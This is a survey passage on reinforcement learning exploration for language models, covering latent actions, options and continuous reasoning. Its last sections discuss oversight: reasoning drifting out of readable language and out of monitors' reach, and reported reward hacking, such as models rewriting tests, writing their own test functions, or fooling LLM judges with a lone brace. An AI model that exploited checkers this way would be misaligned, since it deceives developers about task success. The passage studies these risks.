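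RLAD also needs outside help to get started. Among the models that Qu and colleagues tried without further training, only o4-mini wrote abstractions that consistently improved results on grade-school problems. When they trained one model to both propose and use abstractions, it soon lost the ability to propose them. Szot and colleagues used such a single-model version as their RLAD baseline, so SGE's lead over it is weak evidence about the original two-model method. Still, a small model can learn to propose useful abstractions. With abstractions from RLAD's trained writer, o4-mini's accuracy rose from 80.4% to 85.8%.

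These experiments show that putting earlier attempts, reports of failure or another model's suggestion in the context can make rare strategies common. None of them shows a model proposing a strategy that it had no realistic chance of writing before.

### Removing the strategy prompt

If the gains disappear without the strategy, training has taught the model to use strategies but hasn't changed how it solves problems by default. SESA's update avoids this by reinforcing each solution as a response to the original problem, without the strategy sketch. On AIME 2024, tested without sketches, the model matched its baseline at pass@1 and beat it by 9 points, or about three of the 30 problems, when given more tries.

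Strategy nudging needs an extra step to achieve this transfer. Its main update trains the model to answer prompts that name a technique. A second term, policy correction, takes the same rollouts and strengthens or weakens them as responses to the plain prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PC}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\hat A\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_0)\right]$$

Here $x_0$ is the problem without a technique and $\hat A$ is the normalised advantage. Average accuracy on plain prompts was 56.0% without this term, almost the same as GRPO's 55.7%, and 59.8% with it. Across five benchmarks, the full method with eight rollouts per problem matched GRPO with 32 and used about a third of the training compute.

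The model trained with nudging also used one rare method more often on its own. It solved an AIME 2025 geometry problem six times with the shoelace formula, which gives a polygon's area from the coordinates of its corners. The model trained with GRPO used the formula only once on that problem and failed all 32 tries.

RLAD's gains depend more on having the abstraction available. On AIME 2025, the trained solver scored 42.5% with abstractions and 38.0% without them, about the same as the 37.9% from ordinary DAPO. On a set of harder problems, it still led DAPO by about two points without them. The tuned openings provide no gain once their vectors are removed, because the model's own parameters never change.

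Guided-RLVR raised pass@1 on MATH problems from GRPO's 62.1% to 65.6%. Choosing the connectives at random gave 63.4%, always choosing "Wait" gave 63.9%, and skipping the controller's initial training gave 64.0%. So both the controller's choices and other parts of the method helped. One of those other parts is a small bonus for reasoning that makes a correct answer more predictable. Without it, pass@1 fell to 62.0%. Yang and colleagues note that their experiments don't establish how often the model uses the steering words once the controller is removed.

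Szot and colleagues tested their SGE-trained models without reflection, so the gains don't depend on seeing old strategies. But they kept the prompt that asks for a strategy and report no test without it, so it's still unclear whether the gains depend on that prompt.

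## Exploring with learned actions inside the network

A model has to write out a strategy in words one token at a time. A latent action is a higher-level action represented by numbers that change how the network computes its next several outputs, so a single sample can affect many later tokens. A learner can search over these numbers directly, but people can't read them as they can the plans in Strategy-Guided Exploration.

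### Options

The idea comes from hierarchical reinforcement learning, which divides a task between a policy that picks subtasks and policies that carry them out. The standard higher-level action in this field is the option. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, define it as a triple:

$$o = \langle \mathcal{I}, \pi, \beta \rangle$$

The initiation set $\mathcal{I}$ contains the states in which the option may start. The option's own policy $\pi$ selects basic actions while it runs, and the termination function $\beta$ gives the probability that it stops in each state. For a robot, opening a door could be an option. The option can start when the robot is in front of a door, its policy controls the motors, and it stops when the door is open. A high-level policy picks an option, lets it run until it stops, and then picks another.

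Options can turn hundreds of basic steps into a handful of choices. For example, an episode of 300 steps with four basic actions at each step has about $4 \times 10^{180}$ possible action sequences. With ten options that each last 50 steps, the learner makes six choices and has only a million sequences to search. Credit assignment also becomes easier, because the final reward has to be divided among six choices instead of 300.

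Learning options from reward has often failed. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) notes that policy gradient methods for learning options often converge to degenerate ones. For example, an option that lasts one step is just a basic action, and one that lasts the whole episode leaves the high-level policy nothing more to choose. Reward alone does little to prevent this. As Klissarov and colleagues point out, basic actions can always represent the best policy, so a learner loses no reward in the end by ignoring the hierarchy. Finding good options can also take more experience than solving the task without them.

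### Subgoals in a model that only predicts actions

Kobayashi and colleagues at Google look for options inside a model that has already learned to predict behaviour. They call their method internal RL and test it in two simulated environments.

The first environment is a seven-by-seven grid with four walls and eight coloured cells. The agent has 100 moves to step on the colours in a set order, and stepping on a wrong colour ends the episode. In the second, a four-legged robot called the "ant" does the same on a four-by-four grid with four coloured cells. It has 500 time steps and moves by applying torque at eight joints. In both, the agent earns a reward of 1 for completing the whole sequence and 0 otherwise.

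The researchers first train a sequence model from scratch to predict the next action, and usually also the next observation, in recordings of expert agents. The recordings contain no rewards and no labels for the agents' goals. In the grid world, the colours come in four fixed pairs, and each pair is a subgoal. Every recorded task has three subgoals in sequence. The new task has six, and none of its five transitions from one pair to the next occurs in the recorded tasks.

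Although the model only learns to predict one step at a time, its activations contain some information about the current subgoal. A linear classifier applied to them identifies the subgoal about 30% of the time in the early layers and about 50% from the middle of the network onwards, compared with about 25% for random guessing among four subgoals.

To test whether these activations also control behaviour, the researchers trained a separate matrix $U$ for each subgoal, which edits the activations $e_t$ at one layer:

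$$e_t \leftarrow e_t + U_t e_t$$

The researchers left the sequence model unchanged. When the right matrices were switched on in the right order, the model solved the new, longer tasks with a high success rate. The edit worked best near the middle of the network. At this stage, the researchers still supplied the subgoal labels themselves.

### Finding the subgoals without labels

The next stage removes the labels. A second network, the metacontroller, learns to produce the matrices while the sequence model stays frozen. At each step, an encoder proposes a code $\tilde z_t$, a list of eight numbers, and a switching gate $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the proposal to use:

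$$z_t = z_{t-1} + \beta_t \odot (\tilde z_t - z_{t-1})$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entrywise multiplication. A gate value of 0 keeps the previous code, and a value of 1 replaces it with the proposal. A decoder then turns $z_t$ into the matrix $U_t$. The code works like a label for an option, and the gate determines when that option stops.

The metacontroller learns from recordings of experts, again without rewards. During this training the encoder sees the whole trajectory, including the future. It needs the future because an agent heading for the red cell may take the same first steps as one heading for the green cell. The gate sees only the past, so it can still work when the agent acts for real. The loss at each step is

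$$-\ln p(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, z_{1:t}) + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_t, \Sigma_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

where $o_{1:t}$ are the observations so far, and $\mu_t$ and $\Sigma_t$ are the mean and covariance of the encoder's proposals. The first term is low when the edited model predicts the expert's action well. The second limits how much information the encoder can pass on. Without it, the encoder could use its view of the future to give away every action. The second term also keeps the proposals close to a standard normal distribution, so that random draws from that distribution produce sensible behaviour later.

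After training, the gate stayed almost closed most of the time and opened when the expert moved on to a new subgoal, even though nothing in the loss directly penalizes frequent switching. The codes kept only some of their meaning in new situations. Inserting a code for "go to blue" partway through an episode raised the ant's rate of reaching blue from 23% to 36%. Another code raised the success rate from 10% to 24% on a transition that never occurred in training.

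### Reinforcement learning over codes

An agent that is acting can't see its own future, so the last stage replaces the encoder with a small policy that sees only past activations. This policy is the only part that reinforcement learning changes. The frozen model and the rest of the metacontroller become part of its environment, and an episode runs as follows:

1. The policy draws a code.
2. The decoder turns the code into a matrix, which edits the middle layer.
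3. The sequence model samples basic actions one after another under this edit.
4. When the gate rises above a threshold, the policy draws a new code.
5. At the end of the episode, the update strengthens or weakens all the codes drawn, depending on the reward.

For comparison, the researchers applied a version of GRPO to the sequence model's basic actions. Sampling these actions one at a time, the model completed the new task only about once in a million episodes. At that rate, a million episodes have a 63% chance of containing at least one success. The model mostly reproduced sequences from the recordings and did not try new combinations of subgoals.

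A simplified calculation shows how much codes could help. If every code reliably led to one of the four subgoals, a policy choosing codes at random would complete the required sequence of six subgoals once in 4,096 episodes on average. Real codes are less reliable, but the policy can learn which ones work best.

| Method | Difference from internal RL | Result within a million episodes |
|---|---|---|
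| Internal RL | None | High success rate |
| GRPO | Samples basic actions, with no codes | No learning |
| No switching | Draws a new code at every step | Relatively high success rate at first, but no learning |
| Co-training | Trains the sequence model and metacontroller together | Success rate near zero |
| CompILE | Earlier hierarchical method that doesn't read a pretrained model's activations | Success rate near zero |

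Kobayashi and colleagues report the median of 30 runs for each method. Finding successes is only part of the problem. The version without switching found some early on, but each grid-world reward applied to as many as 100 choices instead of about six, which makes it much harder to tell which ones mattered.

With co-training, the gate opened only once, at the start of the episode, for most values of $\alpha$. A single code therefore covered the whole episode, which is an example of the old problem of degenerate options. This probably happened because the encoder receives the entire route and can describe it in one code, which a sequence model that is still training can learn to decode. A frozen model can't adapt in this way, so the metacontroller has to use the subgoals the model already represents.

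Subgoal discovery depended partly on reward, because the researchers chose the training settings for every method, including the baselines, that gave the best results in the reinforcement learning stage. The metacontroller needed cleaner recordings than the sequence model, and it compressed subgoals into codes better when the experts behaved almost optimally. Human text contains many detours and mistakes, which could make training the metacontroller harder.

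The larger uncertainty is whether internal RL would work on language. These models had only six or eight layers, with 256 numbers per activation, and learned from scratch on recordings of movement rather than text. The researchers also designed the tasks around a few reusable subgoals, and a proof or a program may not divide into subgoals as neatly. The researchers warn against reading too much into the size of the advantage in such a controlled setting, and name language model reasoning as a promising area in which to try the method.

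### Pruning the action space before reinforcement learning

Some work on language models moves the search for higher-level actions to an earlier stage. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL*, study mid-training, a further round of pre-training on expert data that comes before reinforcement learning. They argue that its main job is to narrow the full set of actions to a useful subset $\hat{\mathcal{Z}}$. The final policy's shortfall from the best possible value then has two parts:

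$$V^* - V^\pi = \underbrace{\big(V^* - V^*_{\hat{\mathcal{Z}}}\big)}_{\text{pruning}} + \underbrace{\big(V^*_{\hat{\mathcal{Z}}} - V^\pi_{\hat{\mathcal{Z}}}\big)}_{\text{reinforcement learning}}$$

The pruning error is how much even the best policy limited to the subset loses because the subset lacks some useful action. The remaining error is how far the policy found by reinforcement learning falls short of that best policy.

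According to one theorem, the number of expert demonstrations needed to keep the pruning error small grows in proportion to the size of the smallest subset of actions that is nearly sufficient for every task. If 50 reusable skills can replace 1,000 basic actions, mid-training needs roughly a twentieth of the demonstrations.

Another theorem limits the number of rounds of policy iteration, a classical method that repeatedly computes the value of the current policy and improves it. With $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, the limit is of the order of

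$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|\,\big(|\hat{\mathcal{Z}}| - 1\big)}{1 - \bar\gamma}, \qquad \bar\gamma = \sup_{s,z}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\tau} \mid s, z\big]$$

where $\tau$ is the number of steps that an action lasts and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $1/(1-\bar\gamma)$ is 100 if every action lasts one step and about 10.5 if every action lasts ten. Longer actions therefore cut the limit to about a tenth, and a smaller set of actions cuts it further. The number of states for a language model is astronomically large, so the theorem is useful for its direction and not as a forecast of training time.

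### Comments as higher-level actions

RA3, the method Zhang and colleagues derive from this theory, uses Python code as its expert data and treats each line as a basic action. Before each line, the model either continues directly or writes a comment of up to 16 tokens explaining what comes next, such as creating a dummy node at the head of a list. A comment usually stays relevant for several lines, so it serves as a temporally extended action.

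The comments have no correct version to copy, so the model learns them by reinforcement learning. The reward at each step is

$$\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, z_t) - c\,\mathbf{1}[z_t \text{ is a comment}]$$

where $a_t$ is the line that the human programmer actually wrote, $z_t$ is the model's choice to continue or comment, and $c = 0.05$. A comment that raises the total log-probability of the lines it gets credit for by 0.08 earns a net 0.03, while one that raises it by only 0.03 loses 0.02. Credit extends over at most five steps. After this stage, the model trains by ordinary next-token prediction on code with the useful comments added.

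The charge $c$ determines whether the comments cover more than one line. With a very small charge, the model commented before nearly every line, which did not shorten the horizon. With a charge of 0.2, it stopped commenting. At 0.05, it commented before fewer than 40% of lines.

The researchers compared RA3 with ordinary mid-training on the same data, about a billion tokens of code. The table gives average accuracy per try over four programming benchmarks, measured before any reinforcement learning on programming problems.

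| Model | No mid-training | Ordinary mid-training | RA3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.3% | 25.3% | 29.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.9% | 41.7% | 46.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 47.7% | 48.9% |

RA3 also raised pass@5 by 1.5 to 3.5 points over ordinary mid-training, and its gains were smallest for the largest model. In later GRPO training on programming problems, the RA3 models learned faster and reached higher scores than the other models.

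These results fit the theory, but they don't test its central claim very directly. The GRPO stage sampled one token at a time as usual, and the abstractions were ordinary text. There are also far more possible 16-token comments than tokens in the vocabulary, so the set of higher-level actions need not be small. The comments may have helped mainly because they made the reasoning behind the code explicit, and explicit reasoning is useful training data whether or not it narrows the search.

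### Codes that steer a language model

Yu, Su and Abdullah (2026), in *Dynamic Latent Routing*, put discrete latent actions inside existing language models. Their method, DLR, divides a text into chunks of four tokens and assigns each chunk one of 32 codes. Each code $a$ has its own vector $e_a$, which the method adds to the hidden state $h_t$ of every token in the chunk, at one chosen layer:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha\, e_{a}$$

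A small routing network reads the hidden state of the chunk's first token and gives each code a probability. For every training text, DLR samples eight sequences of codes and keeps the one that makes the text most likely. It then updates the router to make that sequence more probable, and also updates the code vectors and the language model.

This method searches over latent actions to predict known solutions. It scores a sequence of codes by the likelihood of the training text, so a code is never rewarded for leading to a correct answer that is not in the text. The chunks also have a fixed length, so the method does not learn when a code should stop.

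After one pass over each training set, DLR scored on average 6.6 points higher than supervised fine-tuning with the same data and number of updates, across six models and four sets of questions. For example, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K was 82.1% with DLR and 75.4% with supervised fine-tuning. DLR uses more computing power per update because it has to score several sequences of codes.

A version with a single code, which leaves the router nothing to choose, still scored about 2.4 points higher on average than supervised fine-tuning. So part of the benefit comes from adding a learned vector, and the larger part from having several codes to choose from. Replacing the router's choices with random codes lowered Qwen models' accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, by 4.8 to 11.7 points, which confirms that the choices matter.

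The codes can also correspond to recognisable steps. A tiny model trained on six-digit arithmetic used one code per digit of the answer, and particular codes came to mark operations such as carrying a one. On examples with many carries, swapping one code corrected 27% to 31% of the model's wrong answers.

Yu and colleagues also prove that General Dijkstra Search finds the best way to reach a goal by joining shorter policies. DLR uses the same cycle of searching, selecting and updating, but replaces the exact search with a learned router and eight samples, so the proof does not guarantee that DLR finds the best sequence of codes.

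In *OLLM*, Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri (2026) explicitly build a language model around options. The model has ten latent options at each position, and each one shifts the final hidden state and so the next-token probabilities. During training, an encoder receives the correct next token and picks the option that should lead to it. A small policy learns to imitate the encoder's choices without access to that token.

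On olympiad mathematics, ordinary fine-tuned versions of a small reasoning model peaked at 51% correct answers. The option-based model could reach about 70% with a perfect chooser that always picked the best option, but this is an upper limit, not the score of a working system. A perfect choice among ten options can convey up to 3.3 bits about every token, so some of the gain may come from the chooser.

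Each of these options also lasts for only one token. Choosing among ten options is simpler than choosing among a whole vocabulary, but an answer of 1,000 tokens still takes 1,000 choices. So far the policy only imitates the encoder, and training it with reinforcement learning is planned.

### Continuous reasoning steps

Related research replaces written reasoning with continuous, or "soft", steps. Instead of choosing a token, the model feeds a vector back into itself as the next input. The vector can be a hidden state or a weighted mixture of token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input. If the model gives "so" a weight of 0.6 and "but" a weight of 0.4, its next input lies between the embeddings of the two words.

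This changes the medium of reasoning from tokens to continuous vectors but does not introduce a longer time scale. Although one continuous step can replace several tokens, the model computes a new vector at every step instead of keeping one choice until a stopping rule ends it.

Continuous steps also make reinforcement learning harder. The policy gradient needs a probability for every action, and a language model computes one for every token it samples. A continuous step has no such probability because the network calculates a single vector from its input. Repeating the calculation gives the same vector, so there is also nothing to explore.

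*TARPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much variety this removes. Using ordinary written reasoning, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct averaged 31.5% with one try and 74.4% with 32 tries across five mathematics benchmarks. Using mixtures of embeddings for every reasoning step, it averaged 28.1% with one try and only 35.7% with 32.

Their remedy is a small router that chooses at each step between an ordinary token and a mixture. Its choice has a probability, so reinforcement learning can train the router together with the model. With the router, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 averaged 84.5% on pass@32, compared with 82.9% with GRPO. Nearly all of that difference came from three of the 40 problems in one benchmark, so there is little evidence that the router widens the search beyond ordinary token sampling.

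You, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy*, keep every reasoning step continuous and construct a substitute for the missing probability. They make the steps vary with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. To score a vector $h_t$, they repeat the step several times with different parts switched off and fit a normal distribution to the results, with mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$. In $d$ dimensions, the logarithm of its density is

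$$\log \tilde\pi(h_t) = -\frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma_t^2) - \frac{\lVert h_t - \mu_t\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

If the final answer is better than average, the update moves $\mu_t$ towards the vector that the model used, and otherwise it moves $\mu_t$ away. The method also learns when to stop reasoning and write the answer. This stopping rule ends the whole chain of thought, whereas an option's stopping rule ends one action, after which the policy chooses the next one.

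The researchers tested the method on grade-school mathematics with GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and a Llama model with one billion. It raised pass@16 in all 12 comparisons. Averaged over three benchmarks, pass@16 rose by 1.0 to 4.3 points and single-answer accuracy by 0.1 to 2.7 points. So reinforcement learning can improve continuous reasoning. However, these models and problems are small, and the normal distribution only approximates how the vectors vary.

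### When the needed action is missing

The main objection to all compact action spaces is that they speed up search only if they contain the behaviour the task needs. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot with a fixed skill for opening doors. The skill saves the robot from relearning motor control for every door, but it may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. A robot that chose each movement separately could still find the solution.

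In the earlier example with six decisions and a thousand routine tokens, suppose a controller has four codes for each decision, one of which is right, and the model completes the routine tokens as reliably as before. Choosing codes at random then succeeds about once in 11,000 rollouts, compared with once in 2.7 million for token sampling. But if the codes fully determine the decisions and the right code is missing for even one of them, no number of rollouts will produce a success, while token sampling would eventually succeed.

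Learned actions for language model agents can fail in this way. In *Latent Action Reparameterization for Efficient Agent Inference*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) add new symbols to a model's vocabulary, each of which stands for a recurring stretch of text, such as the fixed wording of a search tool call. They do this to speed up inference, and they train the model by distillation instead of reinforcement learning. With Qwen3-8B, the symbols cut action tokens by 27% on a trivia benchmark without lowering accuracy.

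The method uses symbols to replace only stretches of text whose continuation is predictable, and leaves details such as search queries in ordinary text. An agent can't search for the British prime minister after Arthur Balfour, for example, if a general symbol has replaced the query. When the researchers let symbols replace more and more of the text, performance eventually collapsed instead of declining gradually.

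Internal RL is less rigid than a fixed set of actions. Its codes are continuous, so the policy can use codes that never appeared in training, and the frozen model still samples basic actions, which leaves some probability for behaviour that no code represents. But Kobayashi and colleagues tested only new combinations of familiar subgoals. Their experiment shows that a learner can reach a solution it has almost no chance of sampling directly, provided the recordings cover the solution's parts, but not that the learner can invent a missing part.

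One way to avoid excluding solutions is to let the high-level policy choose basic actions as well as options, which the standard framework allows. The learner can then handle the stuck door, but it has more choices to search and may return to working one step at a time. Another way is to keep updating the set of actions. Kobayashi and colleagues point to an older proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a system alternates between learning to predict its experience and using what it has learned to generate new experience through reinforcement learning. The system could then learn new options from new behaviour that succeeds. Kobayashi and colleagues went through these stages only once in their own experiments.

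## What wider exploration means for human oversight

People can't read a latent code directly, and reinforcement learning may also make ordinary written reasoning harder to follow. Developers and monitoring programs check the text a model writes before its answer for mistakes and bad intentions, which works only if the words keep their usual meaning. A verifiable reward scores only the final answer, so it doesn't reward the model for keeping its reasoning readable.

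In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) call a model's movement away from ordinary human language "language drift". For example, one small model they trained on word problems wrote reasoning that confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

### What the proofs establish

Sullivan and Koller measure drift by the KL divergence between human writing and the model's:

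$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{human}}(z, y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z, y \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $z$ the reasoning and $y$ the answer. Drift is large when the model gives very low probability to text that people would write.

Their first theorem shows that when the reward is for the right final answer, training can start from any model and pass through a sequence of checkpoints along which the average reward never falls while drift grows without limit. The proof mixes the starting model with a policy that always gives the best answer after the least human-like reasoning possible. Increasing that policy's share never lowers the reward. The second theorem shows that supervised fine-tuning keeps drift below a fixed limit if each checkpoint predicts the training text at least as well as the one before.

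Both theorems assume that texts have a maximum length and that people, models and training data give every possible text a nonzero probability. They leave out how gradient updates work, so they show what the reward permits but not what training is likely to produce. Sullivan and Koller point out that a supervised run can drift further than a reinforcement learning run in practice. The supervised limit may also be too high to matter, because it depends on the largest ratio between human and training-data probabilities for any text, and these ratios multiply over tokens.

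The first theorem does not cover training that also scores the reasoning. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), for example, describes GRPO training with rewards from both a reasoning monitor and an outcome check.

### Whether readable reasoning must cost reward

According to the third theorem, for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher maximum reward. Sullivan and Koller take this to suggest that developers can't make the reasoning of frontier models easier to monitor without harming performance. But that conclusion follows only if drift means unreadable text, and their definition of drift is broader.

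Suppose people solve a set of problems correctly 90% of the time. A model writes the same right and wrong solutions as people, in the same words, but makes a mistake only once in 1,000 tries. Its drift is

$$0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.999} + 0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.001} \approx 0.37$$

Drift is 1.06 with one mistake in a million tries and infinite with no mistakes, even though each solution is one that a person might have written. Under this definition, being right more often than people counts as drift, so the theorem doesn't show that readable reasoning limits reward.

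Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers. They argue that it still matters on problems too hard for people, where human reasoning mostly leads to wrong answers. If a model kept the same reasoning but gave right answers, its words would have to mean something different. However, a model could also write correct reasoning that people can follow but rarely produce. For example, the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture was new, and a mathematician soon improved on it, although a finished proof is usually easier to read than the reasoning that led to it.

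Sullivan and Koller did not test the third theorem, and they note that the amount of drift needed for good performance probably varies between tasks. Other evidence suggests that some ways of keeping language ordinary do limit performance or reward. When DeepSeek trained R1, rewarding the model for staying in one language made its reasoning more readable but lowered its performance. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) found that a stronger KL penalty kept text more similar to human writing but limited the gain in reward. These results cover two particular methods and don't show that every method must have such an effect.

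### Drift on unfamiliar problems

To find out when drift occurs, Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on GSM8K, some by reinforcement learning and some on worked solutions, with five runs for each combination of model and training method. They then cut each model's reasoning off at ten different points and asked three other small models to guess its final answer without seeing the problem. They counted the reasoning as legible if the guesses matched that answer from early cutoffs.

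| Base model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The last column compares the area under the two legibility curves, and a negative value means that reasoning from models trained with reinforcement learning was harder to follow. Comparing checkpoints with similar accuracy gave similar results. The base models often generated new questions after answering, so the first column counts a problem as solved if either the first or the last answer was right. About two-thirds of Qwen's gain came from learning to stop after the first answer.

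Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift arises when a model has to discover new behaviour, as Llama and Gemma did, and not when training draws out what the base model can already do. Evidence from three models is suggestive at most. Llama's gain also may not count as new behaviour in the debate over whether training sharpens existing abilities or discovers new ones. If Llama solved every problem 8% of the time before training, a group of 64 rollouts would contain at least one success 99.5% of the time.

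A model will also seem less legible on the legibility test if it leaves its main calculation until the end, even if it writes plain English. The test's comparison is with models that learned to copy worked solutions, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning made the reasoning less readable than the base model's.

When models were trained from the same Llama or Gemma model, those trained with reinforcement learning had more trouble following each other's reasoning than those trained with supervised learning. This suggests that each reinforcement learning run changed the model's reasoning in a different way, so a model with the same training may not reliably monitor another.

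None of these runs varied how widely the model explored, so the link to exploration is indirect. An outcome reward doesn't depend on wording, but a bonus for unfamiliar text can encourage strange wording. *CDE* (2025), which rewards answers to which the model assigns low probability, therefore caps its bonus at a fraction of the original reward. Novel text can still be readable. Tuyls and colleagues trained a model with a novelty bonus, and the base model gave its answers low probability, but this doesn't show that people would find them hard to follow.

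### Reading strategies and latent actions

When a model writes its strategy in words, a person can check it before the model acts. In the phone task from Strategy-Guided Exploration, for example, an overseer could read that the agent planned to open a menu. But the model might not follow the plan it wrote.

One way to test whether a model's written reasoning or plan affects its behaviour is to swap the text and see whether the behaviour changes. Sullivan and Koller replaced models' reasoning with a different trace and measured how much less likely the original answer became. In one reinforcement learning run per model, the probability fell by an average of 0.90 for Qwen, 0.69 for Llama and 0.34 for Gemma. Swapping an agent's plan for a different one would similarly show whether its actions depend on the plan. Even if they do, the plan could leave out the real reason for them.

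The words in a strategy could drift from their ordinary meaning too, because the reward depends on whether the task succeeds, not on how the strategy reads. In RLAD, the trained writer's abstractions also helped o4-mini, which had not trained with that writer. This is some evidence against drift, because the text must have kept enough of its ordinary meaning for a different model to use it.

A latent action comes with no description, so in internal RL researchers can find out what a code means only by watching what it makes the agent do. A label based on past behaviour can be unreliable in new situations. For example, the "go to blue" code had only a modest effect there. Codes that the policy finds during reinforcement learning may have no label.

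Learned controllers may also serve as interpretability tools, since the controller in internal RL found the model's subgoals without labels. An overseer could record when the controller switches codes and review those few switches instead of every move. They could also insert a code and watch the result to test whether it causes a behaviour, which they couldn't do by reading a plan.

A small, fixed set of codes, like the one in Dynamic Latent Routing, would be even easier to study because researchers could test each code. The evidence that codes match recognisable steps comes from simple settings, so researchers don't yet know whether codes would reveal an unwanted plan in a capable language model.

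### When the rare success is an exploit

Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the checker instead of doing the task. If one rollout in a group of eight exploits such a flaw and the other seven fail, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would give a lone correct solution. Exploration that searches for rare successes can therefore also find and reinforce rare exploits.

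Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this with language models as checkers. Some of these judges accept a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. The researchers define a pattern's exposure as

$$N \times \hat p \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

where $N$ is the number of rollouts per step, $\hat p$ is how often the model produces the pattern, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is how often the judge accepts it. With 256 rollouts, a pattern that appears 2% of the time and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3 rewarded rollouts per step.

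Only 19 of the untrained model's 174,760 answers contained any of the 14 patterns studied, and no exploit took hold in 300 steps. The researchers therefore added the patterns to its fine-tuning data at different rates. An exploit then took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. The pattern that the judge accepted most often did so in only six.

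All 12 cases occurred on hard problems, where developers most want wider exploration. Honest successes were rarer on these problems, so each accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage it had on easy problems. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also found that hacking rose with difficulty for most of the five models it tested, although it did not train them.

### Where exploits come from

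Exploits depend on coverage just as honest solutions do. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) puts the Countdown number game in two Python files, one for the solution and one for the test. A model can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the puzzle's numbers or rewriting the test. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone.

The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 solutions by o4-mini, 1.2% of which cheated. Most of these models went on to cheat during reinforcement learning. By the end, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated 96% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B still hardly ever did. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning kept Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating near zero and gave the highest true success rate of any condition. In principle, a model could also influence its own training through what it samples,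 since updates can directly strengthen only what appears in its rollouts.

Finding an exploit doesn't guarantee that training will strengthen it. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each, as well as the correct one. Before training, wrong answers made up an average of 12.8% of the probability the network gave to rewarded answers. When the accepted wrong answer was different for each problem, training cut this share to 2.5%. When it was the same for all 64, the share ended at 16.0%, with a wide margin of error, and at a higher learning rate the share rose by 60 percentage points.

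The problems all train the same network parameters, so rejecting a wrong answer on one problem also makes that answer less likely on the others. A trick that works on only one problem is therefore less likely to spread than one that works on most.

### Whether more exploration means more hacking

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on the amount of exploration. It reports 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems with two known loopholes, one of which let the model write its own test function and pass it. The researchers recorded the first step at which at least half of the rollouts cheated.

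Using more rollouts per problem, within a range of 16 to 64, could make cheating take over at an earlier training step. Deng and colleagues explain that a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare exploit, which training then strengthens. But they count training steps, and an earlier step doesn't necessarily mean fewer rollouts. A step with 64 rollouts per problem samples four times as much as one with 16, so if cheating took over at step 50 instead of step 100, the model would still have produced twice as many rollouts by then.

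The order of the problems also mattered. Starting with easy problems led to earlier cheating than many other orders did, possibly because it left until the end the hard problems, which had few honest successes to compete with the exploits. The researchers used a simulator of the training process to choose four orders, which delayed cheating by an average of 97% compared with four standard orders. These orders also slightly raised the share of correct, honest programs before cheating took over.

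None of these experiments tested whether the kind of exploration matters, for example by varying the training temperature, an entropy bonus or a reward for variety. Wider exploration could either strengthen or weaken the learning of exploits. Pass@8 training would give about 7.5 times the usual weight to a problem that the model can solve only with an exploit that works 1% of the time. But a wider search may also find honest solutions, which reduce an exploit's advantage. If three honest rollouts in the group of eight succeed alongside the exploit, its advantage falls from +2.65 to +1.

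Rewards for variety add a second target that a model can exploit. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) notes that on hard problems, producing a different answer is much easier than producing a correct one. Its method therefore caps the variety bonus and gives it only to correct answers. But an exploit that passes the checker counts as correct, so an unusual exploit could receive both the correctness reward and the bonus.
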